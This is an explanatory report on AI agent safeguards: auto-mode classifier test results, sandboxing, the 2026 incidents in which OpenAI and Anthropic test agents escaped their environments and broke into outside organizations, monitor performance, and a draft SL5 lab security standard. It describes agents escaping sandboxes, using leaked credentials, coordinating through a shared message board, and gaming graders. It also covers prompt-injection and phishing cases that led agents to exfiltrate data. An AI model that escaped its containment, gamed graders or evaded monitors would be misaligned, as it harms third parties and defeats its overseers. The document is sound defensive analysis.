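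That small gain would take a lot of work. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers who perform like the testers would have to read about 175,000 actions to stop one dangerous action that the classifier missed. At five seconds an action, that would take more than 240 hours.

A more attentive reviewer would change the result. If someone caught 80% of dangerous commands, and their misses were independent of the classifier's, the two together would catch 97.8%. The retailer can't expect an 80% catch rate from a person who answers 200 prompts a day, but it might get one from an administrator who sees three requests a week, each with a trusted description of what the command will do.

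### How much the comparison shows

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making auto mode the default. According to Anthropic, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and for interactive terminal sessions generally since version 2.1.283. The company also sells the long-running work that auto mode makes practical. It chose the dangerous commands used in the study and has published only a summary of it.

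The post gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it unlikely that the classifier was blocking nearly everything, but that rate was measured on an earlier version and different material.

The testers may have been either more or less careful than ordinary users. They knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. But they had no work of their own to lose on that computer, so they may have been less alert than a developer looking at a command that would delete their own project. Some may also have just wanted to finish a paid task.

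The larger problem is that the study didn't measure how often reviewers miss a bad request in rare approvals that they expect to be serious, such as deleting a production database. Each tester saw one bad prompt among routine ones, which is a fair test of how people use Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so its advice is narrower than the headline result might suggest.

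Anthropic's other evidence also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was in either mode overall.

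Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the changes also helped with attacks Anthropic hadn't studied.

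Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, trying each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, the classifier contributed very little to this result.

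The same test is more informative about an automatic reviewer from OpenAI. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. Willison (2026), the programmer who warned of the "lethal trifecta", wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

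### An independent test with 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, had already published a much worse result in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each request had a clear purpose, but the agent could mistake its target. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs for other tickets.

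A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorized in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode, inside isolated test systems. It attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something the user had not authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized changes, or 19.8%.

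The classifier did not review 93 of the 253 changes. These were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review, on the assumption that version control can undo them. Version control could not undo edits to some of the files in the test. Ji and colleagues found that, of the 160 changes the classifier did review, it missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

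| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11.0% |
| Anthropic, March: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, all changes | 142 | 81.0% |

The choice of cases probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic's August commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. In the independent test, a command to cancel the wrong job looked almost the same as a command to cancel the right one, and only the user's authorization distinguished them. The classifier often could not have known whose job it was, because Anthropic removes the command results that might contain the owner's name. Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's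 17%, because they deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorized.

The harm was also less severe in some cases, because Ji and colleagues counted any unauthorized target, including jobs on a low-impact development system. When they moved the same kinds of task to a high-impact system, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Auto mode blocked more changes on the high-impact system but was worse at telling authorized targets from unauthorized ones, blocking 34.8% of the authorized changes and only 25.3% of the unauthorized ones.

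A Claude model labelled the actions as harmful or harmless. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, so labelling errors could shift the results somewhat but could not explain the difference between 81% and 17%. Since Ji and colleagues ran their test, Anthropic has added default rules that cover similar mistakes, such as a change to a shared computing cluster that affects more than the user named. A repeat of the test might give a lower figure.

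The relevant rate for the retailer depends on what its agent does. Anthropic's figures are the better guide if the agent might try to upload the customer table to a stranger's server, and the independent figures are better if it works among many similar customer records, jobs or databases. Ji and colleagues found that clearer requests did not consistently lower the miss rate. The classifier missed 80.8% of harmful actions after the most explicit requests and 87.8% after the vaguest, but the rate was lowest for requests in between.

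Auto mode still helped a little overall. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no checks. All of the gain came from restarting services, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The rate stayed the same for deleting branches and cancelling jobs, and fell slightly for removing stored files.

### Judging a command by its effects

Better rules can't give the classifier information that isn't in the command. A command that rebuilds a program does whatever the project's build file specifies, so the same command may delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another.

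Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Shall We Approve?* with a benchmark of 682 coding tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks under auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. On the 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a program that the command started, the rates were 62.7% under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. These rates don't describe Anthropic's product exactly, because the agent was another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's classifier model. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which could account for part of the difference.

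Wu and colleagues propose Caper, which combines a sandbox with a model that approves or blocks commands. Caper first runs a command in a container with no network connection and records which files it changed and which connections it attempted. The model then judges this record. If it approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. When Caper replaced the classifier and the rest of Claude Code stayed the same, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

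The record also helped the model recognize when a command was harmless. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same command. Caper's approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the record and 1.0% with it. The median approval took about three seconds either way.

Caper can't reverse anything that has left the container, such as an email or a change to a remote database, so it runs commands with the network off. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper. The retailer could use the same idea by running its provisional transaction before approval instead of after, so that the reviewer sees how many customers the command removed.

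### What the sandbox stops regardless

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from the company's agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown as agents get more access. A human approver or a classifier makes a harmful action less likely to run, and a sandbox limits the damage if one runs anyway.

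InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* reports that, in an exercise at Anthropic, a test team used a phishing message to trick an employee into giving Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for approval would have achieved little, because they believed the task was legitimate. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would also have found that the user had requested the transfer. By August, Anthropic had put such transfers in a category that the classifier should never approve, but the classifier still has to recognize them.

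A sandbox that lacked the credentials, or had no route to the outside address, would have stopped all 25 attempts. Either restriction works whether the cause is a deceived user, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's similar point that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter.

If the retailer's developer ran the whole agent in a sandbox, the agent could not change files outside the project folder, send the customer table to a server that isn't on the approved list, or use a database credential it cannot reach. These limits would hold even if the developer approved every prompt and the classifier missed every danger.

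The sandbox would not protect the project folder, because the agent must be able to make changes there. Data sent to an approved domain is not necessarily safe either. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a malicious file once caused Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The sandbox allowed this because it had to let the agent contact Anthropic's servers. According to InfoQ, Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, so the agent can no longer upload to somebody else's account.

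The retailer would have the same difficulty when it asked the agent to clear old customers. The sandbox would have to give the agent access to the live database, and it could not distinguish a correct deletion from a wrong one. The retailer would then depend on a narrow database credential and on the person or classifier reviewing the command. Since the sandbox would already have removed most routine prompts, the administrator might have enough attention left to read this prompt.

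## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

A sandbox limits the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent only if its boundary is in place and holds. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their agents had reached the internet from test environments meant to be offline and had then broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents got past a working restriction, while Anthropic's had an open connection because the restriction was never in force.

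Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems. They turn off the classifiers that normally block attacks during such tests, because the tests would otherwise measure the classifiers as well as the model. This leaves mostly the sandbox to contain the agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

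### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied the software packages agents often need to install.

On July 9, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. But the package service could make outside connections that the agents could not, and it had a flaw that nobody had yet reported. The agent got out through the service, as others had the day before.

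The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material that would help with their tests. Between July 10 and July 13, they used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, together with flaws in the company's systems, to gain more and more access. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

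Hugging Face's restrictions blocked some of the agents' actions. One agent obtained the credentials of a single machine, but the systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Elsewhere, agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to a whole cluster of machines.

OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for the answers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. In both accounts, the agents attacked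 another company to get a better test score.

The test made this more likely. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that can't complete a task often looks for a way around it, so Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution.

### Warnings from May to July

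OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On May 12, an agent left a note in the package service asking for a missing file, and other agents found it and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen the notes and some forbidden internet access.

On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

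The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent succeeded on July 8, less than 47 hours after the service came back.

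Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitors raised the decisive alert on July 19, 11 days after the agents got out, and it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while dealing with the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI found out its own agents were responsible.

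Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

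### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three, which affected three organizations. All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, the security company whose staff helped write the agenda on agent reviewers. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left machines connected to the internet when they should have been offline.

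Anthropic had also told the models in writing that they had no internet access. The statement was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the registry automatically removed it about an hour later. A research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

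The earliest of these attacks happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found test runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

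Reviewing only a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic had generally done with its tests, can easily miss events this rare. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A sample of one run in 100 would have had less than a 6% chance of including any of the six.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a test, and both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took unauthorized actions online. According to OpenAI, the institute said one possible cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the connection. Anthropic now recommends giving agents instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling them they have no access. The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the agent access, when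 a claim of no access would mislead it.

### Testing the boundary from inside

The two companies' failures need different remedies. OpenAI needed a boundary that would hold even if one of its services had an unknown flaw. Anthropic could have found its mistake by trying to open a web page from the test machine.

Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the agent is isolated before each evaluation by trying to connect to the internet from the agent's own machine. The attempt passes through every setting and device between the agent and the internet, so it shows what the network actually blocks, while the network's settings show only what an administrator meant to block.

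OpenAI's sandbox might well have passed a simple test of this kind, since it blocked the direct connection on July 9. A tester also has to try every service the agent can use. People may not think of every route, so Anthropic asks partners to have the model itself try to escape before the real evaluation. The partner should supervise this attempt closely, cut off the internet and ideally run the whole test inside a second sandbox.

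A short trial may miss a rare escape. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out in any one run, and the runs are independent. A partner that tried 100 runs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an escape, but 3,000 real runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length when an evaluation will have hundreds or thousands of runs.

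The boundary also needs retesting whenever the system changes. In September, a few weeks after OpenAI began tightening its research networks, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found. The company said there was no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", but this does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

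The retailer could run a basic version of this test in a few minutes. An employee would use the agent's machine to try to open an outside website, log in to the live database and read the backups. Any attempt that succeeded when it should have failed would reveal a gap. A similar check at Replit would have shown Jason Lemkin's team that the agent could reach the live records. The test would not find an unknown flaw in a package service, so the retailer would still want to keep valuable credentials off that machine.

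### One shared service for 1,200 agents

OpenAI put each agent in a separate sandbox, partly to keep trouble in one from spreading. But all the agents could write to the same package service, and until early July many shared a credential for it. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 7 and 13, and about 700 took part in the attack.

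A rare discovery is much more dangerous when agents can share it. If 1,200 agents can't communicate and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, about one of them will get out. If that agent can leave instructions for the others, all 1,200 might. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, so agents in later tests could use them without having to find them.

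The service also kept material after the agents that wrote it had finished. On July 19, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator control. Deleting each sandbox at the end of its run would not have prevented this.

OpenAI removed the shared credential when it rebuilt the service in July, but the agents soon found another way to leave notes. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster, so that breaking one set does not open a route to the internet.

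A company could instead give each agent its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. This takes more storage and maintenance than one shared service, and an agent that needs an unexpected package has to wait for someone to add it.

The same problem could undermine a second agent's review. If the retailer's coding agent and reviewing agent can both write to one folder, the coding agent can leave the reviewing agent instructions on what to approve. Their decisions would then no longer be independent, even if the agents ran on separate machines and used models from different companies.

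### What the monitors caught and missed

Before the attack, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated them on internal use of its advanced models and on its main training runs. They did not cover every run in which a model used tools and were not running on the tests that led to the attack. The alerts in June and July came from ordinary security and reliability monitoring, which responded to network scans, a crashed service and unusual requests for access.

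OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested the tools on an incident it had already studied, and it gave no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff on duty on June 27 did not act on an alert.

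OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Unlike the missile crews' timer, this would stop the agent even if the watcher was asleep.

Anthropic ran its own monitors on records of the incidents it had disclosed in July.

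| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's auto mode classifier | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New live monitor that blocks actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| New monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the reasoning monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic withholds an agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier to prevent this kind of mistake. But a monitor that can't read the reasoning misses useful evidence. OpenAI found that, in their reasoning, its models were very explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders.

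Mythos 5's written reasoning also predicted its actions poorly. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that it might cause harm but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs.

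Training can make a model's reasoning even less informative. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs.

Agents may also find ways around the monitor. In October, METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

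OpenAI treats monitoring as one of three safeguards. Monitoring detects bad behaviour so that staff can respond, training makes the behaviour less likely, and security measures limit what the agent can reach. The security measures still work when a model's reasoning is misleading, and a monitor may detect an agent probing a boundary before the agent finds a flaw. But an agent that escapes its sandbox must not be able to switch off the monitor.

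### Paused training and evaluations

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, although the share varies widely between jobs.

Both companies also paused work while they made repairs. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Work paused | Length of pause | Outcome |
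|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, after the September incident | 11 days | Ended on October 1 |
| Anthropic: outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Ended by August 31 |
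| Anthropic: its own cyber tests of unreleased models | Brief | Ended by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Mostly ended, with some still paused on August 31 |

OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* reports the August 28 restart. Anthropic said the training environments that were still paused needed either a manual review or a newer version of its classifier, and Axios also reported this in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

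OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It resumed training in October without internet access, which limited what its agents could do. The agents' unauthorized activity also created work for other organizations, and OpenAI had informed more than 100 of them about it by late October.

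## A draft security standard for AI laboratories

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, proposes that AI laboratories do their most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. It appeared four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The security specialists who wrote it belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose 100 or so technical participants include engineers from leading AI laboratories. The draft acknowledges help from OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

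SL5 is short for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024. A laboratory at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They think states will have strong reasons to attempt such an attack once a laboratory is close to automating its own research.

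The main target would be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model on other computers without the owner's classifiers or monitoring.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialized chips, and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the default path laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The draft is still at an early stage, and *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists it as version 0.1, last updated on June 4.

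### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The laboratory would develop, train and use its most sensitive models on what the draft calls the SL5 Network. It would have an air gap, meaning no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The laboratory could still link its own sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, over encrypted lines.

Each of these lines passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. An attacker who knows a flaw in one device still has to defeat the other, whereas two devices from the same supplier might share the flaw. The NSA calls this its "Rule of Two", which is unrelated to Meta's rule for agents.

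The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the models' weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single facility and runs only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. A researcher elsewhere on the network can query the model but can't copy it.

An isolated network still needs data from outside, and that data may contain planted instructions. The laboratory would therefore receive the data in a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review all or some of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a planted instruction could still reach an agent inside the network. The air gap would prevent the agent from emailing secrets to the attacker,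 but the agent could still sabotage the laboratory's research.

### How a slow connection protects a large file

Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. This protects the weights because they are an enormous file, while most of what has to leave the enclave is text. Under the draft, each laboratory sets its own limit, so the figures below are only illustrative.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, which makes a file of two terabytes. If the file has S bytes, the limit is B bits per second and the thief can use a share p of the connection, the theft takes

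8S / (pB) seconds

| Limit on outbound data | Thief's share of the connection | Size of the file | Time to steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | All | 2 terabytes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | All | 2 terabytes | 6 months |
| 1 megabit per second | One tenth | 2 terabytes | 5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | All | 0.5 terabytes | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | One tenth | 0.5 terabytes | 15 months |

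A thief who used the whole connection would block the laboratory's own work, and somebody would probably notice. Using a tenth of it would be harder to notice but would take ten times as long. In the last two rows, the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which may make the stolen model somewhat worse.

The limit gives the laboratory time to detect the theft. OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after its agents got out. In that time, a thief using the whole connection would have copied about 6% of the full file, which would not work as a model. But the earliest of the attacks that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, which would have been long enough to steal the compressed file.

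At four bytes per token, a connection of one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or the output of roughly 600 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A laboratory that needed more capacity could remove the models' reasoning before their answers left the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. If nine-tenths of the output was reasoning, the same connection could serve about 6,000 agents. But any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave, and the laboratory would have to test and sign the monitor's software too.

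The limit protects small secrets much less. A password or a new training method might fit in a few kilobytes, which would take a fraction of a second to send. The retailer's customer table, at 400,000 records of one kilobyte each, would take less than an hour. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the laboratory needs to send.

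A thief could also avoid the limit by taking different parts of the file from several enclaves at once. If five enclaves held the same model, this would take 37 days instead of six months. The thief would still have to get the file out of the wider SL5 Network, but one person could then carry it out on a small drive. The laboratory would encrypt the drives it needs for legitimate transfers that exceed the limit, but their safety would also depend on the people who handle them.

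### Two people in the room, two approvals for the weights

The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. The highest is for custodians of the weights, and only they may enter the secure areas, called Red Zones, without an escort. A custodian must escort anyone else throughout their visit, including staff at the second-highest level, and the laboratory must log everything the visitor does.

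Two authorized people must also be present at all times, a rule similar to the one in the missile crews' no-lone zones. Thiergart and colleagues presumably mean whenever anyone is inside, because they also describe alarms for empty rooms. Red Zones may not contain cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment, so an escort probably couldn't supervise a visitor by video call.

The escort rule could be very expensive. Every place from which staff can use the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, including the San Francisco office. If 200 researchers without the top clearance worked there and one custodian could watch five of them, the office would need 40 custodians just to watch them. The laboratory could instead give most of the researchers the top clearance, but then many more people could enter without an escort. The draft doesn't say how many people one custodian may escort. It also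 doesn't require escorts to understand the work, and a lack of such understanding was the weakness of Microsoft's digital escorts.

The draft also requires two approvals for some operations, adopting control AC-3(2) from NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to NIST, dual authorization mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". NIST treats "two-person control" as another name for this, but the approvers need not be together, unlike the two people in a Red Zone.

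Each laboratory decides which commands need two approvals, with emphasis on those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian. NIST also suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people don't have repeated chances to conspire.

Thiergart and colleagues want technology to enforce the approvals, and one option they give is to split a cryptographic key. In a simple version, the laboratory generates a random string as long as the key, combines the two and destroys the original key. One custodian gets the random string and another gets the combined result. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, but together they reconstruct it. An administrator who could switch off an ordinary approval program still couldn't decrypt the weights without both parts. This protection ends once the custodians combine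 their parts, because anyone who can then copy the complete key no longer needs the custodians.

NIST warns organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Similarly, if an agent started corrupting a training run at three in the morning and stopping it took two approvals, the damage would continue until a second person woke up. The draft repeats NIST's warning but doesn't propose an emergency procedure.

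A laboratory could require two approvals to copy or release weights but let one person stop a model. The Air Force similarly lets a single launch centre block a launch but not order one. A disloyal employee could stop models to delay research, but the laboratory would probably lose hours of work rather than its weights.

### Agents inside the air gap

Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to do much of the research on this network. A model running in an enclave would write an experiment and send the code to the wider network, where it would run on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges before anyone had fully reviewed it. A model in an enclave could also write a general plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

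This arrangement keeps unreviewed code away from the weights. Running in an enclave doesn't by itself give a model access to its own weights. The enclave's software uses the weights to compute the model's answers, and the model could copy the weights only if it had a tool that could read them or found a flaw in that software.

The draft describes a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. It might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab's systems. Thiergart and colleagues say this version includes no measures specific to misaligned AI because the defences against states already address much of the same threat, and that later versions will probably address it more directly. The Task Force's purposes include containing loss-of-control risks, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of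 the Task Force's director.

Some of the rules apply to agents as they are, while others assume a person with a body.

| Rule in the draft | Does it restrict an agent? |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Yes, unchanged |
| Limit on data leaving an enclave | Yes, unchanged |
| Only signed software in an enclave | Yes for code the agent writes, but not for its answers |
| Two approvals for operations on weights | Yes, if both approvers are people |
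| Two people present in a Red Zone | No, since the agent never enters the room |
| Continuous escort | No, although the laboratory can log what the agent does |
| Background checks and interviews | No |

An agent could work all night in an empty building without breaking the two-person rule. Even if two custodians sat next to the machines, they couldn't see the agent's commands. The laboratory would need a separate rule about who or what reads those commands, and the draft doesn't provide one.

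The draft also doesn't say whether an agent can count as one of the two approvers. The word "individuals" suggests people, and at least one approver must be a custodian, who is a vetted person. But if the other could be an agent, a disloyal custodian would only have to persuade or trick that agent to get the second approval. A laboratory that wants two human approvals should say so in its policy and not issue approval credentials to agents.

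The air gap and the bandwidth limit do the most to contain an agent. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a confined machine on the SL5 Network, they could not have reached Hugging Face unless they also crossed the air gap. But they would have been on the same network as the laboratory's research and its other agents, and could have looked for flaws in the enclaves.

The strength of the machines' confinement therefore matters a great deal, but the draft says little about it beyond requiring limited privileges. It doesn't prohibit shared services like the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The NIST control on data theft does call for regular tests that try to get data out, but the draft lets each laboratory decide how often to run them.

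Defences against states overlap less with those needed to stop sabotage by an agent. An agent that writes training code could ruin an experiment with one plausible-looking line. This would use almost none of the bandwidth and would not require anyone to enter a room. Testing might catch the mistake before the code ran in an enclave. On a confined machine, however, the code could run and produce a false result before a person read it, and researchers might base their next decision on that result.

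### What Anthropic already does

Anthropic had some milder versions of these controls by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported then that any employee who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically after a limited time. The approval requirement is close to the draft's dual authorization, but Anthropic did not say that the second person had to have a higher clearance.

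Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the limits as preliminary and explains that unusual traffic can reveal an attempted theft, which security systems can then block. The limits were not yet low enough to meet the draft's requirement, which would slow a thief even if nobody noticed the theft. Anthropic hoped to lower them until a thief would have great difficulty finishing before being detected, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks.

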